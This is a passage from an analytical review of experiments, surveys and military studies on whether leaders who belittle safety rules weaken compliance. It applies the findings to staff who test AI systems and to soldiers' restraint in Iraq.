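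Amore and colleagues conclude that only leaders who choose freely and control pay influence workers' choices, but their results do not establish that control of pay is necessary. A leader's free choice of the computer multiplied the odds that a worker would choose it by about 2.6 where the leader controlled pay, and by about 1.7 where the leader did not. Only the larger figure is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. The two estimates together rest on just 27 occasions when a leader freely chose the computer.

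Workers whose leader used the computer had about a quarter lower odds of reporting a six, whether the leader had chosen the computer or a rule required it. A rule that binds only the leader may therefore discourage some lying, even if it leads nobody to volunteer for checks.

Leaders who controlled pay tended to give a smaller share to workers who had not copied their reporting method, but the pattern was statistically significant only when the leader self-reported and the worker chose the computer. These leaders were penalising workers for letting themselves be checked, and did so most when the firm had earned little. Workers did not learn of the cuts until the experiment was over, so the cuts cannot have changed anyone's behaviour. In a real office staff would notice, and a manager could discourage engineers from asking for outside review by giving smaller bonuses to those who did, without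 saying anything against safety.

Amore and colleagues also asked participants what conduct others would find acceptable, and found no significant differences between treatments. This conflicts with the shift that d'Adda and colleagues found. But Amore and colleagues had only ten firms in each treatment, so they could easily have missed a real shift.

### Supervisors' daily remarks in a factory

Evidence from a working factory is valuable because real employees know their bosses and can lose their jobs. Zohar and Polachek ran their randomised study of supervisors' everyday remarks in a heavy manufacturing plant with 364 workers. Slides by Zohar (2014) on the project give "Take a break if you're tired" as an example of a message about safety and "This job must be completed on time" as an example of one about speed. The slides describe safety messages as weak and transient.

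Zohar and Polachek prepared the feedback by asking seven to nine workers under each supervisor what the supervisor had said in their most recent exchange. Supervisors in the experimental group, but not the control group, then had two individual feedback sessions on how far they combined safety and productivity when they talked to their crews.

Zohar and Polachek surveyed workers eight weeks before and eight weeks after the 12-week programme. Safety climate, safety behaviour, teamwork and scores from independent safety audits all improved significantly in the experimental group. Only safety behaviour changed in the control group. The audits are the most persuasive result, because workers asked repeatedly about safety might give better survey answers without working more safely. The change in the control group suggests that some of the reported improvement in behaviour would have happened anyway,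 or that it spread between crews in the same plant.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisors' words, because they knew their crews were being asked about them and may have become more careful in other ways too. This problem is greater in an earlier experiment, *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002). Supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers, and minor injuries fell. But their own managers saw the same figures and used them to stress that safety had priority over speed and schedules, so the supervisors had an incentive to change as well as a message about safety.

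Other trials are scarce. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* included only one randomised trial aimed at safety climate or norms, Zohar's 2002 study, and no studies of attempts to change safety culture. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) point out that earlier experiments had concentrated on how supervisors deal with employees. They tested a broader programme on 520 health-care employees in five organisations. Climate and behaviour scores were higher afterwards than in a control group that had started at the same level. Within the programme, scores were higher among employees who saw their supervisor support it, though people who already liked their supervisor may have rated both that support and safety more favourably.

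All of these field experiments tried to make work safer, because it would be unethical to train supervisors to belittle machine guards and then count the injuries. The factory studies therefore show that supervisors can strengthen safety norms, but not whether supervisors' contempt for safety rules weakens those norms by as much. People might react more strongly to permission to skip a tedious task than to encouragement to do it. But a crew that has seen someone lose a finger may ignore a supervisor who jokes about guards, so contempt could also have the smaller effect.

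### What carries over to AI staff

The laboratory results apply most directly to work that nobody else can check. An engineer who leaves an awkward paragraph out of a test report is much like a worker who rolls a two and types a five. Both benefit their team, and an outsider would struggle to prove what they did. The results are less informative about an engineer who skips a whole test, because colleagues will notice the missing files and someone may ask for them.

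Orders can remove this kind of discretion. Nobody who used the computerised die could lie about the result, whatever the leader wrote or paid. If a company's software automatically records every test result and sends it to reviewers, engineers can't misreport the results, even after a dismissive speech. The speech could still lead engineers to choose easier tests and reviewers to stop reading the results. The experiments tested only one kind of order, which told leaders how to report, so they are not evidence of how staff respond when an order requires them to do a test properly and a leader then mocks it.

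Leaders' effect on AI staff could be larger or smaller than in the laboratory. Both groups of laboratory researchers suggest that their results understate what leaders can do, because real leaders can also fire and promote people and have years to influence them. That is plausible, but real organisations also have auditors, lawyers, professional standards and supervisors who may disagree with the leader. The participants had none of these, and they were strangers playing for about £20 or €15 in a game where lying hurt nobody badly. An engineer who thinks that a faulty target-recognition system could kill someone may be much harder to influence.

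The distance between leaders and the people they address also matters. The leader of a laboratory firm wrote to three people before every round, and the factory supervisors talked to their own crews every day. A cabinet secretary who addresses a whole department once has far less contact with each listener.

Measuring the response to a real speech is even harder, because so few people miss it that there is hardly anyone to compare the audience with. A company or ministry could avoid this problem by randomly varying the wording of a routine memo about testing. Some teams would receive a neutral version, some a candid one that states how long the test takes, and some a mildly dismissive one. The rules and pay would be the same for every team. The study would measure the share of optional tests each team completed, and outsiders would check what the teams' reports left out.

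Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose 80% of engineers normally run an optional test and the dismissive memo immediately reduces this to 72%, as in the worked example with evenly spread costs. Researchers would need about 440 engineers for each version of the memo to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Because teammates tend to behave alike, each extra member of a team adds less information. With teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates, researchers would need about 840 engineers per version.

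Waiting longer to measure the effect would reduce the number of engineers needed. If imitation eventually brought the share down to 60%, about 150 engineers for each version would be enough, even allowing for the similarity within teams. But a longer wait would also make it more likely that somebody forwarded the dismissive memo to a team meant to receive the neutral one.

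## Surveys of workplaces and research laboratories

Survey researchers cannot vary what leaders say, but they can question thousands of employees who have known their bosses for years. Zohar and Luria questioned 3,952 production workers in 36 factories. The workers filled in the questionnaires during working hours, and the researchers made sure managers could not find out who had taken part.

### What the questionnaires ask

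Each worker rated 54 statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and the researchers kept 32 of them for the final questionnaires. Half of the statements were about top management and half were about the worker's direct supervisor. Some were about communication, such as whether top management "regularly holds safety-awareness events". Others were about conflicts between safety and the schedule, such as whether top management "is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule" and whether the supervisor "refuses to ignore safety rules" in the same situation. Another was about whether the supervisor stays strict at the end of the shift, when everyone wants to go home.

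The statements about conflict are the most useful, because an awareness event is easy for a company to hold. A factory that holds one every month but removes the machine guards whenever an order is late would score well on the first statement and badly on the others. An equivalent statement for the Pentagon engineer would be "My supervisor insists on the full two-week test when the launch is late."

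A group's safety climate score is the average of its members' answers, if the members broadly agree. Beus (2019) points out that researchers who validated earlier climate questionnaires had not checked whether group averages behave the same way as individual answers.

These questionnaires are poorly suited to detecting trade-off claims. Zohar and Luria left out negatively worded statements about supervisors because workers were reluctant to answer them, so a supervisor who mocks safety rules and one who never mentions them would get similarly low scores for talking about safety. If workers hesitate to criticise a boss even on an anonymous form, the worst supervisors' scores may also be too high.

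Researchers also have difficulty separating what leaders say from what they do. Zohar and Luria wrote separate survey statements about top managers' declarations, their enforcement of rules and their support for training. Workers' scores on the three sets correlated so closely (above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match) that the researchers merged them into a single score. Managers who talk about safety may usually enforce it too, or workers may form one overall impression of management and answer every question from it. Either way, researchers cannot tell from a low climate score whether leaders' words or actions produced it.

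### From top management to the work group

Zohar and Luria measured safe behavior through observation rather than workers' own accounts. Over the following three months, observers visited each of the 401 work groups seven times at random moments. They recorded what share of the actions they saw were safe, using a checklist that covered such things as handling machines and wearing protective equipment. On average, 66% of actions were safe.

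Company climate correlated at 0.41 with group climate, which correlated at 0.38 with safe behaviour. Company climate correlated at only 0.20 with safe behaviour, and this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for group climate. They concluded that company climate affects behaviour entirely through the work group. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the data are compatible with either a small direct effect or none. If there were no direct effect, a link as large as the one that remained would still appear by chance about one time in nine.

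Even if these correlations are causal, the effects are modest. The standard deviation of safe behaviour across groups was 12.9 percentage points. If an average company's climate fell by one standard deviation, to a level worse than about five in six others, safe behaviour would fall by about 2.6 points (0.20 × 12.9). A fall of one standard deviation in a group's own climate would reduce safe behaviour by about 4.9 points. In the worked example of the engineers, a speech immediately reduced testing by 8 points. Company climate in these factories would have to fall by about three standard deviations to reduce safe behaviour by that much, which is a lot to expect from one speech. However, factory workers handling machines may respond differently from engineers running tests.

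Among groups whose safety climate differed from their company's by at least one standard deviation, 84.2% had a safer climate than the company as a whole. Zohar and Luria infer that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter than company policy more readily than laxer ones, perhaps as long as the strictness doesn't cost too much. If so, supervisors might be able to protect a safety norm from a hostile leader. But supervisors scored lower on average than top management (3.37 against 3.69), so the result depends on how the researchers put the two questionnaires on a common scale, which they do not explain. The factories' managers had also agreed to a safety survey, and managers who publicly scorn safety rules might be less tolerant of strict supervisors.

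Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues (2009), in *How low does ethical leadership flow*, looked at whether ethical leadership passes down through an organisation in a similar way. They surveyed 195 departments in 160 organisations in the southeastern United States. Employees rated top management and their department manager on ten statements, such as whether each talks about the importance of ethics. Employees and department managers also reported how often people in the department did things like taking property or arriving late without permission.

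Managers reported less misconduct in departments that gave top management better ratings (a standardised coefficient of −0.18). The link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for employees' ratings of the department manager, which had a coefficient of −0.43. Mayer and colleagues concluded that top management's influence passes fully through department managers. However, when employees reported how much their colleagues helped one another, the rating of top management still had a coefficient of 0.28 after the same adjustment, slightly more than the department manager's 0.23. Some influence may therefore reach staff directly.

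The study also shows how easily a survey can exaggerate the link between levels of management. When the same employees rated both levels, the coefficient linking the two ratings was 0.72. When half of each department rated top management and the other half rated the department manager, it fell to 0.36. Much of the original link probably came from people who like or dislike all their bosses, although averages from only two or three raters are noisier, which would also weaken the link. Differences between departments made up only about 4% of the variation in individual ratings of top management, which is surprisingly little for 160 separate organisations.

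Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of restaurants found no significant relationship between ethical leadership and food loss, the difference between a restaurant's expected and actual food costs. Food loss is a more objective measure than opinions of a department. But the restaurant result may have little bearing on safety rules, because staff there faced few ambiguous ethical questions.

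### Leaders whose words and deeds match

A leader who praises safety rules may not enforce them. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues studied this inconsistency in 54 nursing teams (*Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, 2012). According to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk* (2012), the teams worked in four Belgian hospitals, and nurses rated statements such as "My head nurse always practices the safety protocols he/she preaches." They also rated "In order to get the work done, one must ignore some safety aspects," which is close to a claim that safety trades off against effectiveness.

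Nursing teams whose head nurse was more consistent gave safety a higher priority and felt freer to admit mistakes. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer treatment errors to the head nurse, while teams that felt freer to admit mistakes reported more.

Leroy and colleagues found a link between giving safety priority and reporting fewer treatment errors. Infection Control Today presented this as a reduction in errors, but a low count of reported errors can mean either that nurses made few mistakes or that they did not report them. The link was stronger in teams that felt free to speak, where unreported mistakes are least likely, and this favours the explanation that nurses made fewer mistakes.

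In *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues asked 658 nurses in four hospitals in the midwestern United States the same questions three times, six months apart. They measured compliance by asking about workarounds, such as bypassing a safety procedure "because the procedure slows me down". This is close to the situation of an engineer whose leader complains that a test takes too long.

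Nurses who thought their head nurse's words and deeds matched followed procedures more closely six months later (correlation 0.43). (The published table labels the compliance scale "workarounds", but higher scores go with fewer injuries, so they evidently mean fewer workarounds.) Most of this correlation reflects habits the nurses already had. At the start, the head nurse's consistency and the nurses' compliance had a correlation of 0.50, and initial compliance had a correlation of 0.75 with compliance six months later. After allowing for initial compliance, the coefficient for the head nurse's consistency is (0.43 − 0.50 × 0.75)/(1 − 0.50²), or about 0.07. The same calculation for the next six months gives about 0.21. The published correlations don't support the reverse explanation, that nurses who follow procedures come to think better of their head nurse.

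These studies concern leaders who say that safety matters. Halbesleben and colleagues recognise that a leader's words and deeds could also match in disregarding safety, as when a leader scorns tests and then waives them, but they leave that case to future research. Their theory suggests that such consistency would be dangerous. They argue that when a leader's words and deeds match, staff can see clearly what the leader will reward. This clarity should help a leader who wants less testing as much as one who wants more.

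The nursing studies are most relevant to an institution whose managers readily approve exceptions to its official principles on responsible AI. They suggest that staff there would follow the principles less closely and be less willing to admit mistakes. The studies are less informative about a leader who complains about tests but still punishes anyone who skips them, because the researchers did not ask about that kind of mixed signal.

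### Average correlations across many studies

A meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined the results of 90 studies of workplace safety to estimate average correlations. The table gives some of these correlations, which the researchers adjusted upward to allow for random error in the questionnaires. "Individuals" means researchers compared each person's ratings with that person's conduct or injuries, and "groups" means they compared group averages.

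| What employees rated | Compliance, individuals | Compliance, groups | Accidents and injuries, individuals | Accidents and injuries, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate overall | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.39 |
| Management's commitment to safety | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Work pressure | −0.20 | −0.38 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Among individuals, safety climate accounts for about 23% of the differences in compliance (0.48 squared) but only about 2% of the differences in injuries, partly because injuries also depend on luck, including other people's mistakes. Averaging across a group cancels out some of this luck, which may explain why climate predicts injuries much better for groups.

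Surveys of safety climate may not separate the effect of leaders' rhetoric from the effect of haste. In the row for work pressure, groups under more pressure had more injuries, and the correlation (0.33) was nearly as strong as the one for climate. Christian and colleagues count low work pressure as one component of a good safety climate, so a survey that finds a poor climate may have found a rushed workplace, whatever its leaders say about the rules. The group-level correlation between pressure and injuries comes from only three studies, covering 103 groups, so it is much less certain than the overall figure for climate.

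General leadership quality was more weakly related to compliance (0.24) and injuries (−0.16). The compliance figure also comes from just three studies.

Clarke (2013), in *Safety leadership*, compared transformational leaders, who inspire their staff, with active transactional leaders, who monitor work, correct it and reward good performance. Transactional leadership was important for getting staff to follow rules, while transformational leadership mainly encouraged them to take part in safety activities. Leadership affected compliance partly through safety climate. If Clarke is right, a manager who checks test records would do more for compliance than an eloquent speech in favour of testing, and a speech against it might do limited damage as long as the manager keeps checking.

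Haskayne School of Business (2022) describes a meta-analysis by Zhanna Lyubykh, Nick Turner and colleagues, which covered 175 articles and 104,364 employees. Leaders who concentrated on organising tasks contributed most to safety. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, in which studies with weak results are less likely to be published, so the published averages may be too high. The analysis included constructive, passive and destructive leaders. Neither the passive nor the destructive type quite matches a leader who claims that safety rules reduce effectiveness, because a passive leader may never mention the rules and a destructive one may mistreat staff while enforcing every rule.

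Leaders may also change what workers think more than what they do. EHS Today reports a survey of 1,167 construction pipefitters and plumbers in which seven aspects of leadership accounted for 40–45% of the differences in perceived safety climate, but only 15–18% of the differences in compliance and participation. The gap could arise because behaviour has many other causes, or because the questions about leaders and those about climate partly overlap.

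### Answers from the same people

In the studies of individuals that Christian and colleagues examined, 92% of the measures of conduct and injuries were self-reported. This can create a correlation where no real relationship exists. An employee who is fed up with the company may rate the boss badly and also admit to breaking rules, while a more cheerful colleague with the same habits does neither. People who break rules may also blame their bosses to excuse themselves.

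For injuries, the bias from having the same employees report both climate and injuries appears smaller than one might expect. If it were inflating the relationship, employees' own reports should have produced stronger correlations than official or medical records, but they produced weaker ones. Among groups, the correlation between climate and injuries was −0.42 with official or medical records and −0.21 with employees' own reports. Among individuals, the figures were −0.20 and −0.13.

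The figures for individual compliance are much harder to check because so few researchers observed it independently, so the average of 0.48 is likely too high. Zohar and Luria's correlation of 0.38 between group climate and observed behaviour is a safer guide, though they did not adjust it upward for error in the questionnaire.

Official records are weak in a different way, because they omit injuries that employees don't report. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit which suggested that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly for fear of discipline and of losing bonuses. In the hospitals that Halbesleben and colleagues studied, nurses reported an average of 60–71% of their injuries to administrators, and slightly more when the head nurse's words and deeds matched. A bad safety climate can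 thus cause injuries and also keep some of them out of official records, so a researcher who relies on those records would underestimate the harm.

### Injuries that came before the survey

A poor safety climate can lead to accidents, but accidents can also worsen the climate, and researchers often compare a climate survey with injuries from the previous year. To tell the two effects apart, Beus and colleagues separated the studies by whether the injuries or the climate survey came first. In studies of groups, the average correlation was −0.29 between injuries and later climate, and −0.24 between climate and later injuries. Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. The results give reason to think that both effects occur, but they do not establish which is stronger, because each average comes from only ten or eleven studies and the margins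 of error overlap almost completely.

Unlike overall climate, employees' perception of management's commitment to safety correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.30) than with earlier ones (−0.22). A leader's claim that safety rules reduce effectiveness would most obviously damage this component of climate. It was also one of the two best predictors of later injuries that Beus and colleagues examined.

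Many safety climate questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is. This inflates the correlation between climate and injuries, because roofers get hurt more often than clerks under any management. Climate scores also become less predictive over time. In studies that surveyed workers before counting injuries, the correlation was weaker when injuries were counted over a longer period. A survey taken just after a leader's speech would therefore be a poor guide to accidents two years later, even if the speech had changed the climate.

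The effect of injuries on climate could also hide the effect of trade-off claims. Leaders are probably most tempted to call safety rules excessive after a long period without accidents, when employees have had little reason to think badly of management. A survey would then find dismissive talk alongside a good climate. After a serious accident, a leader may demand strict compliance while employees rate management poorly, so a survey would find strict talk alongside a bad climate. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to survey the same staff before and after the leader spoke and record any accidents in between.

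### Applying the findings to research laboratories

Research is much less routine than factory production, which could weaken a distant leader's influence. Zohar and Luria asked workers whether they do their work in exactly the same way every day and whether there is only one way to do it. Company climate predicted group climate better where workers answered yes, but the difference was small. Accounting for it raised the explained share of variation in group climate from 22% to 25%. The result still suggests that a chief executive's remark about safety tests would have less uniform effects in a laboratory, where the head of each research team can decide what counts as enough testing.

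Leaders' claims may also have a larger effect in AI laboratories. Mayer and colleagues repeat a suggestion from earlier theorists that employees look to leaders more when a situation is poorly defined and standards of practice are not well established. Much of AI safety testing fits that description. Mayer and colleagues also suggest that top managers may have more influence in flatter organisations, where fewer layers separate them from ordinary staff. An engineer who hears the chief executive speak every week may not need a supervisor to interpret the message. These surveys did not directly test either suggestion, and both could be true alongside Zohar and Luria's finding. A leader's words might have more influence on average in a research laboratory and also produce bigger differences between teams.

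AI laboratories also differ from factories in who bears the risk. A factory worker who removes a machine guard may lose a finger, but an AI engineer who skips a test mainly endangers people outside the laboratory. The engineer therefore has less reason to resist a leader who belittles safety, and staff injury records would not measure the resulting harm. Treatment errors in hospitals are a closer comparison than factory injuries, since nurses' mistakes harm patients.

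A survey to detect how trade-off claims affect AI researchers would need statements that the standard questionnaires leave out, such as "Senior managers here describe safety tests as a waste of time." It should ask separately about the chief executive and the team leader. Half of each team could rate the leaders while the other half reported how often the team cut tests short, and the surveyors could check those reports against the test logs. The survey would also need to ask about deadlines, to distinguish teams that cut tests short because they shared their leader's contempt for testing from teams that did so because they were running late.

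## Studies of soldiers, commanders and restraint in war

A soldier who ignores the rules of engagement mainly endangers strangers, as does an AI engineer who skips a test, and the soldier may feel safer for it. Military operators of AI systems work under the same rules of engagement, so soldiers' conduct is a closer guide to theirs than factory workers' conduct is. In 2006 General George Casey, who commanded the coalition forces in Iraq, asked for an assessment of his troops' ethics. Warner (2011), in *Engaged Leadership*, calls the result the first systematic study of ethics in a combat zone since the Second World War.

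### What soldiers in Iraq reported

The Army added the questions to the anonymous survey that its Mental Health Advisory Team already carried out in Iraq. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in 2006 (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*), and its successor analysed answers from 2,195 soldiers in 2007.

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the soldiers' answers for 2006 and 2007. In 2006, 37% said they had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces, 13% had damaged property unnecessarily, and 6% had unnecessarily hit or kicked someone. 36% said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant, and 44% for injuring or killing an innocent one. The 2007 answers were all within about four points of these. A passage reprinted in Time, apparently from the same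 survey, says 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Sun Journal reported that 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

Two questions came close to asking about trade-off claims. The team asked soldiers whether members of their unit "modify" or "ignore" the rules of engagement "in order to accomplish the mission". In 2006, 11% said their unit modified the rules and 6% said it ignored them. So some soldiers already thought the rules got in the way of the job, and that their comrades acted on that belief.

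These percentages are rough. In the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), the second team warned that local medical staff and commanders had chosen who took part, and that nobody had validated the ethics questions. The phrase "when it was not necessary" is a particular problem for studying leaders' rhetoric, because a soldier who thinks that smashing a door was necessary will answer "never". If a general persuaded his troops that more force was necessary, they might smash more doors and report less misconduct.

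Soldiers in 2007 rated their ethics training as significantly more adequate than soldiers had in 2006, and they had seen less combat for the time they had been in Iraq. Both changes should have improved their conduct. But after the team adjusted for sex, rank and months deployed, the only significant improvement was a fall from 10.0% to 7.4% in the share who said their unit modified the rules of engagement. Reports of unnecessary damage to property rose from 10.9% to 13.6%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Willingness to report comrades either stayed the same or fell. This suggests that soldiers can receive better ethics training without much change in how they treat civilians or whether they would report one another.

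### Combat, anger and leadership

About 10% of the soldiers and Marines in the 2006 survey said they had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked a noncombatant. Harben reports that this was nearly twice as common among soldiers who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or had screened positive for a mental-health problem.

These three conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. The 2007 team adjusted for the hours soldiers spent outside their base and still found that mental-health problems predicted misconduct. Warner and colleagues, studying a single brigade, adjusted for combat itself and found no link between post-traumatic stress disorder and mistreatment of noncombatants. The link with depression was close to significant, and only 28 soldiers had admitted to mistreatment. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings*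 (2008), a reply to Congress, suggested that misconduct may instead cause the mental-health problems, because soldiers later feel guilty or depressed about things they did in combat.

Combat exposure remained a strong predictor of mistreatment. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher for combat exposure than other soldiers, on a scale from 0 to 45. Warner and colleagues estimate that each point multiplies the odds of mistreatment by 1.07, so an 11-point gap roughly doubles them. A targeting analyst who works at a screen far from the fighting has little of this exposure, which is the best-documented reason for mistreating civilians. Other influences, including what superiors say, may therefore account for a larger share of any misconduct by analysts.

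Differences in combat experience could badly distort a comparison between units whose commanders talk differently. In the 2007 survey, a soldier's company accounted for 45% of the variation in combat experiences, while the groups soldiers belong to rarely account for more than 15% of the variation in how they see their leaders.

The 2006 survey team found that junior leaders, such as squad leaders, had a great influence on their soldiers' mental health, but Harben reports no direct link between leadership and conduct. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes Major General Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, as crediting leadership and training for the fact that troops with violent thoughts had not acted on them. But one in ten troops said they had mistreated somebody.

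*The Effects of Platoon Leader Mental Health and Resilience Training*, a randomised trial with 99 platoon leaders and 276 soldiers at a base in the United States, supports part of that further step. Three months after the training, soldiers whose leaders had received it were less angry than the control group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If anger leads soldiers to mistreat civilians, better platoon leaders might reduce mistreatment. However, nobody in the trial was in combat, and the effect on conduct would probably be even smaller than this small effect on anger.

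### Training that soldiers' own leaders gave

When the 2007 survey showed no improvement, Major General Rick Lynch, who commanded a division in central Iraq, ordered ethics training for everyone under him. In the training, leaders made the opposite of a trade-off claim. They told their soldiers that breaking the rules of engagement could put the mission at risk, and that killing noncombatants hurts both the mission and the unit.

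Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next level, and so on down to the squads. In each session, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes, the leader worked from a script and showed clips from popular films. After a clip from *Three Kings* in which soldiers hesitate over what to do about a man who may be an enemy, the group discussed the rules of engagement. Warner says the planners wanted soldiers to hear from the person who knew them best, rather than from a chaplain, a lawyer or a senior officer.

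Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The first sample answered the 2007 survey three or four months into a 15-month deployment. The second answered the same questions three or four months after the training.

| What soldiers said | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
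| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% (not significant) |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Unit "modifies" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% (not significant) |
| Unit "ignores" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% (not significant) |
| Would report mistreatment of a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
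| Would report a breach of the rules of engagement | 37.3% | 62.0% |

Soldiers became much more willing to report a breach of the rules of engagement, but there was no clear change in how often they said their unit bent or ignored the rules. The sample was too small to show whether this had changed. For "modifying" the rules, the figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points, which would eliminate most of the problem, to a rise of about one point.

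Several details suggest that the soldiers weren't only repeating what their sergeant had told them was expected. The survey was anonymous and came months after the training, and soldiers also reported seeing less mistreatment by others, which is easier to admit than one's own. Before the training, 34 soldiers said they had seen a comrade mistreat a noncombatant and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so. Afterwards, 12 said they had seen it and 12 said they had stopped it. The numbers are tiny, but they are what one would expect if soldiers had begun acting on their new willingness to intervene.

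The more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. Every brigade in the division received the training, so Warner and colleagues could not compare the brigade with an untrained one over the same months. They argue that conduct would probably have worsened without training, because soldiers in the 2007 survey who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse. The U.S. Army team did find that conduct improved in the last four months of a deployment, but soldiers in the second sample were mostly describing earlier months.

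A lull in the fighting is harder to rule out. The questions about combat covered the whole deployment, but the share of soldiers who said the enemy had attacked or ambushed them was 50% in the first sample and 51% in the second, about seven months later, so few soldiers can have come under attack for the first time in between. The enemy may have kept attacking the same patrols. But if the brigade's later months were quieter, some of the improvement in conduct would have happened without any training, since combat was the best predictor of misconduct. Why a lull would make soldiers so much more willing to report their friends is less obvious.

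Even if the training caused the whole improvement, it is unclear whose words caused it. The soldiers heard the message from their immediate leader, and in Zohar and Luria's factories immediate leaders mattered more than top management. But the soldiers' leader was following a general's order and reading from an approved script. Lynch's method shows that a senior commander can reach every squad in a division within about seven weeks by making each level of command repeat the message to the next, and a commander who despised the rules could spread that view the same way.

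### Law, values and the opinion of comrades

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which teaches the law of war to armed forces, has twice studied why fighters respect or break that law. In the first study, *The roots of behaviour in war* (2004), Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard asked what influences the conduct of people who carry weapons, and whether the ICRC's methods of prevention took those influences into account. According to the abstract of the second study, *The Roots of Restraint in War*, they advised teaching the law as a legal and political matter rather than a moral one, and getting armies with a clear hierarchy to build it into their doctrine.

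According to the 2004 approach, soldiers hold fire because their orders require it and their superiors enforce those orders. A minister who mocked the law of war would then do little harm as long as the orders and the penalties for disobeying them stayed the same, but quietly rewriting the orders would be far more dangerous.

For the second study, researchers examined two state militaries and six armed groups to learn who influences their members (ICRC 2018). Oxfam's *What restrains extreme violence* quotes what it considers the most important finding, that the law influences behaviour more when teachers combine it with the values behind it. Soldiers who absorb those values from the people around them are also likely to keep them longer. This builds on the earlier advice. Fiona Terry, a co-author of the study, said in an ICRC statement that formal training in the law "continues to make a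 real difference on the battlefield".

If the second study is right, a leader's contempt for restraint could do harm even if no orders change, because soldiers would take it to mean that people like them do not care about restraint. The contempt might also have no effect. Soldiers learn their values largely from comrades and immediate superiors, and a platoon that regards restraint as part of being professional may dismiss a minister's view because the minister is not a soldier.

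A survey of more than 400 Australian soldiers for the 2018 study suggests how the formal and informal influences combine. In one question, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, soldiers had to weigh a legal assessment and the opinions of other members of their unit. Officers were more likely than enlisted soldiers to be swayed by either, and the two together moved officers most. A leader who turns the unit's opinion against restraint might therefore weaken the effect of legal advice even if lawyers keep giving it. However, the soldiers were responding to an imagined situation, and the enlisted soldiers, who do most of the shooting, were harder to influence in either direction.

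Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, reviewed US Army surveys and similarly concluded that training in the law of war and in norms of restraint can lead to more restraint in both attitudes and battlefield behaviour. Bell works for the ICRC, which has an interest in the answer, but the surveys were the Army's own.

*Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* compared cadets at the Military Academy at West Point, cadets in the Army's Reserve Officer Training Corps and soldiers on active duty. It describes a "combatant's trilemma", in which soldiers believe that protecting civilians means giving up some military advantage or some of their own side's safety. Soldiers who believe this already know what a leader means by saying that restraint has drawbacks. But they may still learn which of the three the leader would sacrifice first, much as the workers Zohar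 studied tried to infer their managers' priorities.

The surveys of cadets suggest that military training can change these preferences but may need to be intensive. After the 2006 survey, the Marine Corps raised its recruits' training in core values from 14 hours to 41.5, according to the Department of Defense. But Lynch's division apparently got large changes from a session no longer than a film.

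Both results could be true, because an hour with a sergeant can change what soldiers think the sergeant will tolerate without changing their values. Warner and colleagues did not follow the brigade long enough to tell whether its soldiers had come to value restraint or only expected their leaders to object to misconduct. If they only expected objections, a commander hostile to restraint could probably undo the improvement as quickly as Lynch achieved it.

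### Senior leaders who scorned limits

American officials scorned limits on force long before Hegseth complained about "stupid rules of engagement". The historian and retired colonel Gregory Daddis gives an example from 1954 in Perspectives Daily (2025). That year, a panel led by the retired general James Doolittle reviewed the CIA's covert operations for President Eisenhower. It described communism as an implacable enemy and advised that "there are no rules in such a game."

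It is hard to show that the Doolittle report made anyone behave worse. The CIA had already helped to overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala, so the panel was endorsing what the agency already did. In the same year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up the armed forces' first common set of modern rules of engagement because they feared that fighting might escalate in the atomic age. The military still adopted new limits that served its own purposes, even though another part of the government scorned limits.

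Interrogators in Iraq received a more direct message. In the late summer of 2003 the top command in Baghdad emailed them that the "gloves are coming off" and asked for "wish-lists" of harsher methods, according to Global Policy Forum (2007), a group critical of the occupation. The command was inviting them to act, much as the laboratory leaders did when they requested high numbers, which is more specific than complaining about rules in general. The message also came with real changes in method. Official investigators had already found serious abuse of detainees before the emails went out, so the message cannot have started the abuse, though it could well have spread it.

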